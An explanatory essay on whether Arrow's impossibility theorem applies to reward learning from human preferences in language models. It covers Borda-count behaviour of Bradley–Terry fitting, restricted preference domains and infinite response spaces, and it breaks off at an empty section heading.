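# Does Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Fit Language Models Trained on Human Preferences?

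## Arrow's theorem and how language models learn from preferences

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a central result of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule can combine several people's rankings into one group ranking while meeting a short list of conditions, none of which looks demanding on its own.

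Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. People known as annotators compare pairs of the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Annotators often disagree, and RLHF turns their conflicting judgments into a single score for each response. This looks much like the problem Arrow studied, and some researchers have applied his theorem to RLHF directly, but whether it applies depends on the details of the theorem and of RLHF.

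### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's setting has a finite number of people and a fixed set of alternatives, such as candidates, policies or distributions of income. Each person ranks the alternatives from better to worse, with ties allowed. A profile is the list of everyone's rankings, and a social welfare function is a rule that turns each profile into a single group ranking. With three people and three alternatives, each person has 13 possible rankings (counting ties), so there are 13³ = 2,197 profiles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The people must choose a rule before they know which of these profiles will be theirs.

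The modern statement of the theorem has five conditions.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a result for every profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking. Complete means that any two alternatives stand in some order or tie. Transitive means that if A is at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the group ranking has A above B.
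- Arrow's independence: the group ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B. If two profiles match, person by person, on those two alternatives, the two group rankings must match on them as well.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference reappears in the group ranking whatever the others prefer.

Arrow's theorem is that with at least three alternatives and finitely many people, no social welfare function meets all five.

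With only two alternatives, majority vote meets them all. With three or more, it is easy to meet any four of the five. Copying one person's ranking violates only non-dictatorship. A fixed ranking that ignores everybody violates only the Pareto condition. Majority vote, taken pair by pair, violates only social ordering, and the reason is a pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785:

| | First | Second | Third |
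| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is coherent, but the majority preferences form a loop called a Condorcet cycle, so there is no best alternative and no group ranking.

Arrow's independence is the least obvious of the conditions, and the same three people can illustrate it. Suppose person 1 had the ranking B, A, C instead, person 2 had C, A, B, and person 3 had B, C, A. Much is different, but person 1 still prefers A to C and the other two still prefer C to A. Arrow's independence therefore requires the same group verdict on A and C in both profiles, however far B has moved. (Economists also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for other conditions, which concern what happens when the menu,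 the set of alternatives on offer, grows or shrinks.)

A social choice function picks a winner for every profile instead of producing a ranking. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that an impossibility theorem similar to Arrow's holds for these functions, so giving up the ranking does not avoid the problem.

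### How power over one pair becomes power over all

Most proofs of the theorem use decisive sets of people, which Goldman (1998) defines in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, a teaching note on Amartya Sen's version of the proof. A set is decisive for A against B if the group ranking places A above B whenever everyone in the set prefers A to B. It is almost decisive if this holds when everyone outside the set prefers B to A. Being almost decisive is the weaker property because it covers only one configuration of opinion about the pair.

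Suppose that one person, Ann, is almost decisive for A against B. Let C be any third alternative, and consider a profile in which Ann ranks A above B above C, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The others may rank A against C in any way.

1. Ann prefers A to B and all the others prefer B to A, so the group ranking has A above B.
2. Everyone prefers B to C, so by the Pareto condition B is above C.
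3. By transitivity, A is above C.
4. By Arrow's independence, the group ranking of A and C depends only on how people rank A and C. The others could hold any view on that pair. So A comes out above C in every profile in which Ann prefers it, and Ann is decisive for A against C.

The mirror image of this argument (Ann ranks C above A above B, and everyone else puts both B and C above A) makes her decisive for C against B. Repeating the two arguments makes her decisive for every ordered pair of alternatives, so she is a dictator. The proof depends most on step 4, which uses independence. Without it, Ann's success on A against C would be established only for profiles that rank B where the argument needs it. Gammie, who wrote out Sen's proof for a computer proof checker in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*, names the appeal to independence as the main complication in formalising this part.

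The rest of the proof finds such a person. By the Pareto condition, the set of all people is decisive. Any decisive set of two or more people can be split into two parts. Suppose the rankings form a Condorcet cycle, where the first part ranks A, B, C, the second part ranks B, C, A, and everyone outside the set ranks C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the group ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, it agrees with the first part against everyone else. If it does not, C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and the group ranking agrees with the second part against everyone else. Either way, one of the two parts is almost decisive over some pair, and the argument about Ann, which also works for sets, shows that this part is decisive over every pair. Because the number of people is finite, repeating this step eventually leaves a decisive set of one person.

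Piggins (2017) notes in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that the spreading step needs transitivity only for strict preference, while the shrinking step needs it for ties as well.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on human feedback begins with a prompt x and some responses to it, which developers usually sample from the model itself. In the basic version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, an annotator sees two responses and picks the better one. In other versions, annotators rank or score several at once. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that developers often break such rankings into pairs. The result is a list of entries, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The entries used to train the reward model don't identify which annotator made each comparison.

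The next step fits a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives each prompt x and response y a numerical score. To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response z is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and the Elo system used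 to rate chess players today is closely related.

Fitting means choosing the scores under which the recorded verdicts are most probable. Equivalently, it means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + exp(−(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In practice r is a large neural network, so training on one comparison also changes its scores for responses that no annotator has seen.

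The last step changes the language model. Seen as a function from each prompt to a lottery over responses (a probability distribution), the model is a policy. Write π₀ for the policy before this stage and π for the policy in training. The standard objective is to maximise, averaged over prompts,

expected reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀: the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies coincide. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, where its text is fluent and where the reward model has seen comparable responses. The number β sets the balance, and a large β means a weak penalty. (Many papers use the same letter for the weight of the penalty itself, which is its inverse.)

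If π may be any policy whatever, the problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, regroup the terms of the objective. For a fixed prompt it equals (1/β) · log Z(x) minus 1/β times the KL divergence between π and the policy in the formula. A divergence is never negative, so the best π is the one that brings it to zero.

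For example, suppose three responses start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the new probabilities are about 28%, 38% and 34%, so the response with the highest reward is still not the most likely. With β = 3, they are about 1%, 13% and 86%. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, inverts the formula to express the reward in terms of the ratio of π to π₀, and fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

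Human comparisons are only one source of training signal. In 2024 Conitzer and colleagues described RLHF as the primary strategy OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to make their pretrained models more capable and controllable. Constitutional AI, a variant that needs far fewer human labels, already existed by then. In this variant, people write a list of principles, and a language model given those principles compares two responses to a prompt. The probabilities it assigns to the two responses become training data for the reward model, which is fitted in the same way as before. Human disagreement now enters when people write the principles, which Halpern and colleagues observe is also an aggregation problem.

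When an automatic grader runs a model's code against a set of tests, or checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, the score does not come from anybody's ranking, so there is nothing to aggregate. Arrow's theorem could be relevant only to the part of training that uses people's conflicting preferences. Halpern and colleagues still describe comparisons as the typical data for reward models in 2026, but their survey of methods does not measure how much comparisons, principles and graders each contribute to any released model.

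### Reward learning as a Borda count

The Bradley–Terry model suits preferences that come from a single taste with some noise. It cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, because if A has a better than even chance against B, and B against C, then A has the highest score and must have a better than even chance against C. When annotators' disagreements form such a cycle, the model is false, but fitting it still produces scores. The question of which scores it produces connects Arrow's theorem to how language models learn from preferences.

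Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 people and three alternatives, which they use to compare voting rules:

| People | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, resolves the cycle with points. Each person gives an alternative one point for every alternative they rank below it, so a first place is worth 2 points here, a second 1 and a last 0. C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20.

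If the 23 people act as annotators and each judges every pair, fitting Bradley–Terry scores to their judgments gives about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. This is the Borda order, which ranks C above B even though a majority prefers B to C.

This holds in general. An alternative's Borda points are the number of head-to-head judgements that it wins, so dividing by the number of judgements gives an average win rate. For a fixed prompt, write P(y ≻ z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and define Borda(y) as the average of P(y ≻ z) over responses z drawn at random from the candidates. Suppose that the data are complete, so that every P(y ≻ z) is known, and that each response can have any score at all. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which goes as follows. A small increase in r(y) changes the loss at a rate proportional to the average, over z, of

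σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z).

At the minimum this average is zero for every y. So the fitted scores must predict each response's average win rate correctly:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response y, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. In the example, C wins 25 of its 46 judgements, or 54%, and the fitted scores predict 54%. But they get the individual pairs wrong, because each response has only one score, which the fit chooses to match that response's average win rate. For example, the scores give C a 51% chance against B, when only 10 of the 23 people (43%) prefer C.

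The result goes back to Zermelo's paper on chess and, later, to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) stated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Proposals to replace the rule now often start from this result. One is *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), named after maximal lotteries, which are lotteries over alternatives that no other lottery beats in expected majority margin.

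The assumptions are strong. Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928* that Zermelo's version needs a balanced tournament, in which every player meets every other equally often. If annotators see some pairs far more often than others, the order of the scores can differ from the Borda order. The result also depends on the logistic curve. Glickman cites a 1963 result of Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber that, among models in which the chance of winning depends on a difference in scores, only the logistic model has fitted scores that always rank players in the order of their total wins. Finally, there may be no best scores. If every annotator prefers one response to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.

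It is less certain how well the result describes real reward models, because a neural network cannot score each response independently of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data, where the alternatives were numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for a was a itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the comparisons came from people with utility 2a and half from people with utility zero, so the average was still a. Scores that tracked average utility would have formed a straight line. The Borda count instead drops at 0.8, from about 0.90 to about 0.45, because half the people put the alternatives from 0.8 upwards at the bottom. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

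They then trained reward models on a public set of comparisons between chatbot responses, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt (a prompt that tries to trick a chatbot into misbehaving) above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness labels alone, 3.7% on the harmlessness labels alone and 25.1% on both. This fits the view that a reward model is a compromise between conflicting judges. It is weaker evidence for the Borda count in particular, because almost any way of averaging the two groups would give a rate between the first two.

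The Borda order carries over to the trained policy only in the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. By the formula for π, this ratio rises with the response's reward, and hence with its Borda count. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, assumes that the compared responses come from the starting policy, which weights the Borda count by π₀. It then states that the ratio is proportional to that count, which is too strong. The ratio is an exponential of the reward, and the reward is a nonlinear function of the Borda count, so the ratio preserves only the order of the counts.

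Developers can also change the rule unintentionally. According to Halpern and colleagues, many treat minority votes as noise and replace the annotators' split votes on a pair with the majority verdict before fitting. Fitting then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Among the 23 people above, each alternative wins one contest, so all three would get the same score.

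Under the ideal assumptions, reward learning is a social welfare function covered by Arrow's theorem, so it must violate one of his conditions. The Borda count meets all of them except independence. The two three-person profiles from earlier show this failure. In the Condorcet cycle, every alternative gets 3 points and the fitted rewards are all equal. In the second profile, B gets 4 points, C gets 3 and A gets 2, and the rewards are about 0.47, 0 and −0.47. Everyone ranks A and C in the same order in both profiles, but A's reward goes from equal to C's to about 0.47 below it because B's position in the rankings changed.

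## What the theorem needs in order to apply to a language model

Reward learning is a case of Arrow's problem if every comparison is known and every response can have any score. Some researchers apply the theorem to RLHF without these idealised conditions. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) does so explicitly, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still cites it as a source on impossibility theorems and RLHF.

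### Mishra's argument and its premises

In Mishra's set-up, each annotator ranks a set of trajectory segments, which are sequences of prompts and answers. Each annotator has a private reward for every step and prefers the segment with the higher total. An aggregation function combines the annotators' rankings into a collective one. Mishra lists four conditions for this function (Pareto, independence, transitivity and no dictator) and uses Arrow's theorem to show that no function meets all four.

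In one of Mishra's examples, 30% of annotators rank three segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. This is a Condorcet cycle. Segment 2 wins on first places, but if segment 3 is eliminated for having the fewest, segment 1 beats segment 2 by 55% to 45%. (Mishra swaps these two winners.) Mishra concludes that there is "no unique voting rule" for training a model while treating annotators equally, and that developers should disclose the rule they use.

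Arrow's theorem allows a developer to treat all annotators equally, as the Borda count does, but it implies that the developer must give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. Different developers may give up different conditions, which is a good enough reason for them to disclose which.

The premise that there are at least three alternatives is the easiest to grant, since almost any prompt has more than three possible responses. But Arrow also assumes a fixed set of alternatives, and in RLHF the model that generates the candidate responses changes during training.

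Mishra also assumes that training turns profiles into group rankings. The input would then have to be a complete ranking from each annotator, not anonymous verdicts on a few pairs. The output is less of a problem. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) get a ranking by listing the alternatives in order of reward, although training then produces a policy. Finally, Arrow's rule is a function, so the same profile always gives the same result. But two training runs with the same annotators can give different reward models, because the sampled pairs and the order of the training examples differ.

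Arrow's theorem also assumes unrestricted domain, which means that any profile of rankings can occur. The proof needs this because it can extend Ann's power from one pair to the next only if people can hold the rankings that the proof gives them. Mishra leaves unrestricted domain out of the list of Arrow's conditions and names it only in a second argument, which uses Sen's theorem about individual rights and does not need independence.

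It is less clear how much people's rankings vary in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result of Liu and colleagues that a Condorcet cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but this cannot hold in general. If people rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%, however many people there are. Adding more responses does make a cycle almost certain. With three annotators who rank at random, any given trio of responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18, so the chance of at least one cycle among 300 responses is above 99%. Real preferences are not random, and in any case the premise concerns which profiles are possible, however rare they are.

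Ge and colleagues study a model in which most rankings are impossible. Each response has a list of numerical features, each person gives every feature a weight, and people prefer the response with the higher weighted sum. The learned reward must also be a weighted sum of the features. With two features, ten responses have at most 90 possible strict rankings, compared with 3,628,800 without the restriction.

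If people rank responses by a single feature, such as length, and everyone wants either longer or shorter responses, the impossibility disappears. A majority vote between the two rankings meets all of Arrow's other conditions if the number of people is odd and at least three. With two features, the impossibility returns, because any three responses that do not lie on a straight line can be ranked in all six ways, and the proof works with three alternatives at a time. Arrow's theorem can therefore hold even when most rankings of the full set of responses are ruled out.

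The last premise is that Pareto and independence are desirable. Mishra introduces them as conditions that any reasonable voting rule should satisfy, and does not separately argue that a training signal should satisfy them. Few people would ask for that argument in the case of Pareto, but independence is much more controversial.

### How training differs from an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the two settings on four points:

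| | Social choice | Preference training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternatives | Fixed and finite | Samples from a structured but infinite space |
| Inputs | A fixed set of voters, who often rank everything | Annotators, perhaps unrepresentative, who each compare some pairs |
| Goal | One winner or a few | A reward function that can score any alternative, even an unseen one |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or the utility lost by these voters | Accuracy of the reward model, or quality of the resulting policy, on all prompts and responses |

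The row about goals exaggerates the difference for Arrow's theorem in particular, because Arrow's rule returns a full ranking, which is closer to a reward function than a single winner is. The other rows describe real gaps in Mishra's premises.

Dai and Fleisig infer that axioms for RLHF must be about scores, and must distinguish what holds for the alternatives and voters seen in training from what holds for all of them. Some familiar axioms, such as the requirement that an alternative ranked first by a majority should win, then have no clear counterpart. They restate others, including unanimity and Condorcet consistency. In their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population scores one alternative above another by more than a margin ε, the learned scores must differ by more than ε in the same direction, even if neither alternative appeared in training. Condorcet consistency normally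 requires a rule to choose any alternative that beats each of the others by majority vote. In their version, the learned scores must follow the population's *average* difference in score whenever it exceeds ε.

This restatement turns the condition into one about total welfare. Suppose two people score A one point above B and a third scores it five points below. A majority prefers A, but B has the higher average score, so the minority's choice wins under the restated condition.

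It also removes the conflict between axioms. A rule that gives each alternative its average score across the population meets the restated versions of unanimity and Condorcet consistency, along with a third condition about agreement between groups of voters. The rule also meets a version of independence, since the difference between two alternatives' averages depends only on people's scores for those two. Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that take rankings as input, so it does not exclude this one. Rankings carry no information about how strong one person's preference is compared with another's.

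Pairwise comparisons do not reveal the averages either, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Suppose that three annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and are indifferent between A and B. They choose A half the time. Now suppose that one annotator scores A four points above B and the other two score A about 1.05 points below B. Together they also choose A half the time, although A's average score is about 0.63 points higher than B's. The pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only those comparisons cannot follow the average in both.

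The Borda count guarantees unanimity (the Pareto condition), but Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. The best-fitting reward can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and for a broad class of other convex losses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters.

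They illustrate the cause with one annotator and three responses. For example, suppose response A has features (1, 0), B has (0, 0) and C has (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1, so she values the responses at 0.5, 0 and 0.005 and prefers C to B. Suppose we then fit a reward whose two squared weights must sum to one. The best weights are very close to (1, 0), because A differs from the other two almost entirely in the first feature, and scoring A well above them reduces the loss far more than correctly ordering B and C, which are nearly identical. With these weights, C scores below B. When several annotators disagree, the same error can occur without an explicit limit on the weights, because any large weight greatly increases the loss on the comparisons that go against it.

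Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles as the voters, in the style of constitutional AI. The Pareto condition, which applies only when voters are unanimous, matters more in this setting because one response can easily be better than another on all of a handful of principles, while thousands of annotators seldom agree completely. They recover Pareto for linear rewards, including on comparisons absent from training, under the idealised assumption that the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction of the feature space and by the same distance. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm with fewer Pareto violations than the linear Bradley–Terry fit. The Borda count violates only independence among Arrow's conditions, so the theorem does not explain why a reward model would violate Pareto as well.

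### What counts as an alternative

Whether Mishra's premises hold depends on what people are supposed to be ranking. Conitzer and colleagues discuss several possibilities, and other papers base their results on different ones.

The simplest choice of alternative is a response to one prompt. Annotators compare such responses directly, and each of Arrow's conditions has a clear meaning. If the set of responses is unlimited, however, theorems for infinite sets are needed. The theorem then applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a developer let one doctor settle every medical prompt and one poet settle every request for a poem. Each would be a dictator in Arrow's sense on those prompts, although neither would control the model as a whole. Conitzer and colleagues note that this choice also leaves open how to generalise beyond a single prompt.

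Dai and Fleisig use prompt–response pairs instead, because a reward model has to score any response to any prompt. Ge and colleagues do the same. However, annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. It is unclear what it would mean to prefer a good sonnet written on request to a correct answer to a tax question. Dai and Fleisig assume that such comparisons make sense. If people had these preferences, Arrow's conditions could be stated easily, but the training data do not contain preferences across prompts. Adding ten points to every score for the sonnet prompt would not change how well the reward model fits the comparisons. The language model also never needs to choose between a sonnet and a tax answer, since the user picks the prompt. Mishra's segments raise the same problem when they contain different prompts.

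A lottery over responses is a more natural alternative for a system that samples its answers. One reason to want a lottery, given by Conitzer and colleagues, is that repeating the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair, since any single answer leaves out some relevant considerations. Arrow's conditions make sense for lotteries if each person can rank them, but people may find it hard to say whether they prefer a 70–30 mixture of two answers to a 50–50 mixture. Unrestricted domain is also in doubt, because people who rank lotteries by expected utility can hold only some of the possible rankings.

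Training directly selects a setting of the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network. Conitzer and colleagues dismiss the set of all possible parameter settings as "conceptually intractable". People could in principle inspect two networks' parameters and rank them, but the task would be unnatural, and we would learn little about the people's values from their rankings.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, get around this without looking inside a network. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model will face a known distribution of choices between two options. For each choice, they multiply the first option's features minus the second's by how far the model's probability of picking the first option exceeds one half. The average over all the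 choices is the setting's *impact*. A person's benefit, compared with a model that picks at random, is the sum of the impact's entries multiplied by that person's weights. For example, if someone values the first option two points above the second and the model picks it 80% of the time, that choice contributes 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6 points.

Each person then has a ranking of parameter settings, and Arrow's conditions can be stated for these rankings. But the rankings are calculated, so they are only as reliable as the assumptions about utilities and future use. They are also restricted, because everyone must rank impacts by a weighted sum.

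People could also rank whole policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) assumes that each person prefers the policy with the higher expected reward under their own reward function. In theory, one could list every deterministic policy, rank the list for each person and apply any voting rule, but the paper calls this "patently impractical". Just ten prompts with five possible responses each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, deterministic policies. The paper therefore works with a continuous space of policies. Arrow's conditions can be stated for policies too, but again nobody states the rankings, so they have to be computed from each person's rewards.

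In Arrow's theorem, the people and the group rank the same alternatives. Conitzer and colleagues observe that people can instead state preferences over one kind of object while the rule selects another. This is standard in RLHF, where annotators compare responses but training selects parameters. The theorem might therefore apply to the reward model without applying to the whole pipeline.

To apply the theorem to the whole pipeline, we would have to work out what people's preferences over responses imply about their preferences over policies. Rankings alone are not enough. If Ann ranks A above B above C, we still do not know whether she would rather have B for certain or a fair coin toss between A and C. We would need to know, or assume, how strongly she prefers A to B and B to C.

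### Three possible verdicts

When some feature of training does not match Arrow's setting, three different conclusions are possible.

If a hypothesis of the theorem fails, the proof no longer goes through, but this alone does not show that a good rule exists. In the example with a single feature, majority vote meets the remaining conditions, so the impossibility does disappear. By itself, the objection to Mishra that annotators never submit full rankings shows only that the theorem does not apply. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) takes a similarly cautious position. It calls Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF because outputs lie in a vast structured space and the model changes as data come in.

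When a hypothesis of Arrow's theorem does not hold for a language model, a generalised theorem may still establish a similar impossibility without it. For example, the version of Arrow's theorem for social choice functions does not need a group ranking. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites another, by Qiu, who proved Arrow-style results for a setting in which the rule is given only a finite sample of preferences and must generalise from it. A proof that drops one hypothesis often strengthens another, so the conditions of a generalised theorem need the same scrutiny as Arrow's.

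Finally, the theorem may apply without ruling out anything we want, because some rule violates only a condition that we have no reason to impose. For example, if independence is a bad requirement for a training signal, the Borda count's failure to meet it is no objection to using the Borda count. Dai and Fleisig lean towards this view. They reject the naive reading of Arrow, that direct public input is hopeless, and argue that which axioms are desirable depends on the context of the decision. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) treat the theorem as a reason to choose deliberately, and design loss functions that correspond to different voting rules. Concluding that the theorem rules out nothing we want requires an argument about which conditions are worth having, as well as the mathematics that shows which ones conflict.

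Whether a language model fits Arrow's framework can depend on what counts as an alternative. If the alternatives are responses, the framework doesn't cover a model that samples its answers. If they are lotteries over responses, the same model has selected one alternative, but we still need to check whether people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough for the proof.

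## Infinitely many possible responses

An election has a short list of candidates, but a language model can answer a prompt with any string of tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. Arrow's theorem sets a minimum number of alternatives but no maximum, so a huge set of responses could avoid the theorem only by making one of Arrow's other conditions fail. An and Du nevertheless count the vast output space among their reasons for treating such theorems as merely suggestive.

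### Why size alone does not help

If responses have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them. For example, a model that has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes at most 1,000 of them has about 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible responses. Without a maximum length the set is infinite, but we can still list the responses one by one, shortest first. Numerical scores can represent any ranking of a set that we can list in this way, so a reward function can express every possible group ranking.

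Arrow's theorem holds in both cases. Suppose a rule for the full set of responses meets all of Arrow's conditions except perhaps non-dictatorship, and consider any three responses. By Arrow's independence condition, the group ranking of these three depends only on how people rank these three, so the rule also works as a rule for three alternatives. By Arrow's theorem, somebody is a dictator over them. If we swap one of the three for a fourth response, the new trio has a dictator too. The two trios share a pair of responses, and the group ranking cannot match two people who disagree about that pair, so the dictator must be the same person. Repeating such swaps shows that this person is a dictator over every pair of responses, however many there are.

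Arrow's theorem does require a finite number of people, and every developer has a finite number of annotators. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, point out that with infinitely many people some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions, although these rules have other unattractive features.

### Infinite sets with structure

The argument about trios relies on unrestricted domain, because people must be able to rank each trio in every possible way. If responses vary along a few dimensions and people's preferences follow those dimensions, many rankings may never occur. Economists have studied this problem for decades, because the alternatives they consider are often points in a continuous space, such as amounts of money for schools and for roads.

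In 1979, Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite proved that the impossibility holds under a much weaker condition than unrestricted domain. Three alternatives form a free trio if people can rank them in every possible way. Each free trio has a dictator, and two free trios that share a pair have the same dictator. If everyone has the same set of possible preferences, and chains of overlapping free trios connect all the pairs that people could rank in more than one way, then one person is dictator over all those pairs. Everyone has the same preference on any other pair, so the Pareto condition makes the group agree with the dictator there too.

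Le Breton and Weymark's survey covers many kinds of preferences, including these:

| Possible preferences | Can a rule meet Arrow's other conditions? |
| --- | --- |
| All continuous preferences | No |
| All continuous, convex preferences for which more is better, with two or more goods | No |
| Closeness to an ideal point, in two or more dimensions | No |
| Single-peaked preferences, in one dimension | Yes |
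| Weighted sums of two features, with positive weights | Yes |
| Weighted sums of three or more features, with positive weights | No |

A preference is continuous if small changes to an alternative never cause a sudden jump in how good it is. Three distinct points can still be ranked in any order, because the preference has room to rise and fall between them. Convexity means that a mixture of two alternatives is at least as good as the worse of the two. It excludes some rankings, but enough free trios remain to connect all the alternatives. Border's 1984 result about ideal points applies, for example, if each person has a favourite combination of length and formality and likes a response less the further it is from that combination. Brandl and Brandt (*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, 2017) observe that all these impossibility results still require the group's preferences to be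 transitive, or at least free of cycles.

In one dimension, preferences are single-peaked if each person has an ideal point and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose people disagree only about how long a summary should be, and their preferences are single-peaked. Then nobody can like 100 words least out of 50, 100 and 200. But in a Condorcet cycle over three alternatives, each must be somebody's last choice, so no cycle can form. Majority vote therefore produces a ranking whenever the number of people is odd, as Duncan Black showed in 1948, and it meets Arrow's other conditions. If the number is even, we can make the total odd by adding imaginary voters with fixed preferences, one fewer than there are real people.

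Two features with positive weights are nearly as simple, because people can differ only in their exchange rate between the features. Suppose everyone wants responses to be helpful and harmless, and three people consider a point of harmlessness to be worth 0.5, 1 and 3 points of helpfulness. If A is two points more harmless than B but three points less helpful, only people with a rate above 1.5 prefer A, so two of the three prefer B, including the person with the middle rate. The majority agrees with this person on every other pair too. This person is not a dictator, because somebody else could be in the middle in another profile. The impossibility returned in the earlier example with two features because the weights there could also be negative.

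In one of these impossible cases, a rule can still make consistent choices. Le Breton and Weymark (2000), in *Social Choice with Analytic Preferences*, consider people with ideal points in two or more dimensions. Their rule chooses the best alternatives from each menu instead of ranking everything, and it must meet versions of Arrow's conditions for choices. One of these, independence, requires that its choice from a menu depend only on people's preferences over that menu. Such rules exist if every menu is a solid region of the space. According to the later survey, this is because a person's preferences over a small region determine their ideal point, and therefore all their other preferences. Two different profiles therefore differ on every menu, so every rule satisfies independence, and a rule can choose the alternatives with the highest total utility.

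This does not carry over to text. Annotators usually see a menu of two responses. Even a long list of responses is a set of separate points, and a person's ranking of them only narrows down their ideal point. Different profiles can then produce the same rankings of a menu, so independence becomes a real constraint again.

Preferences over text don't fit any of these domains exactly. Text is not a continuous space, and adding the word "not" can turn good medical advice into dangerous advice. Reward models represent responses as points in a space of numerical features, but continuity in that space would not remove the impossibility. The exceptions in the table require people to disagree along a single dimension, or only about how much of one feature to trade for another. This is plausible for some prompts, such as a request for a summary, but on politics or religion people usually disagree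 in several ways at once.

Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ strings are gibberish, which everyone would rank below any sensible answer. This restricts people's preferences, but if they can rank the sensible answers in any way, Arrow's theorem still implies a dictator over those answers. If people also have preferences about the gibberish, the rule could let a second dictator rank it. The rule would then technically satisfy non-dictatorship, but few people would call it a fair way to train a model.

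### How likely cycles become

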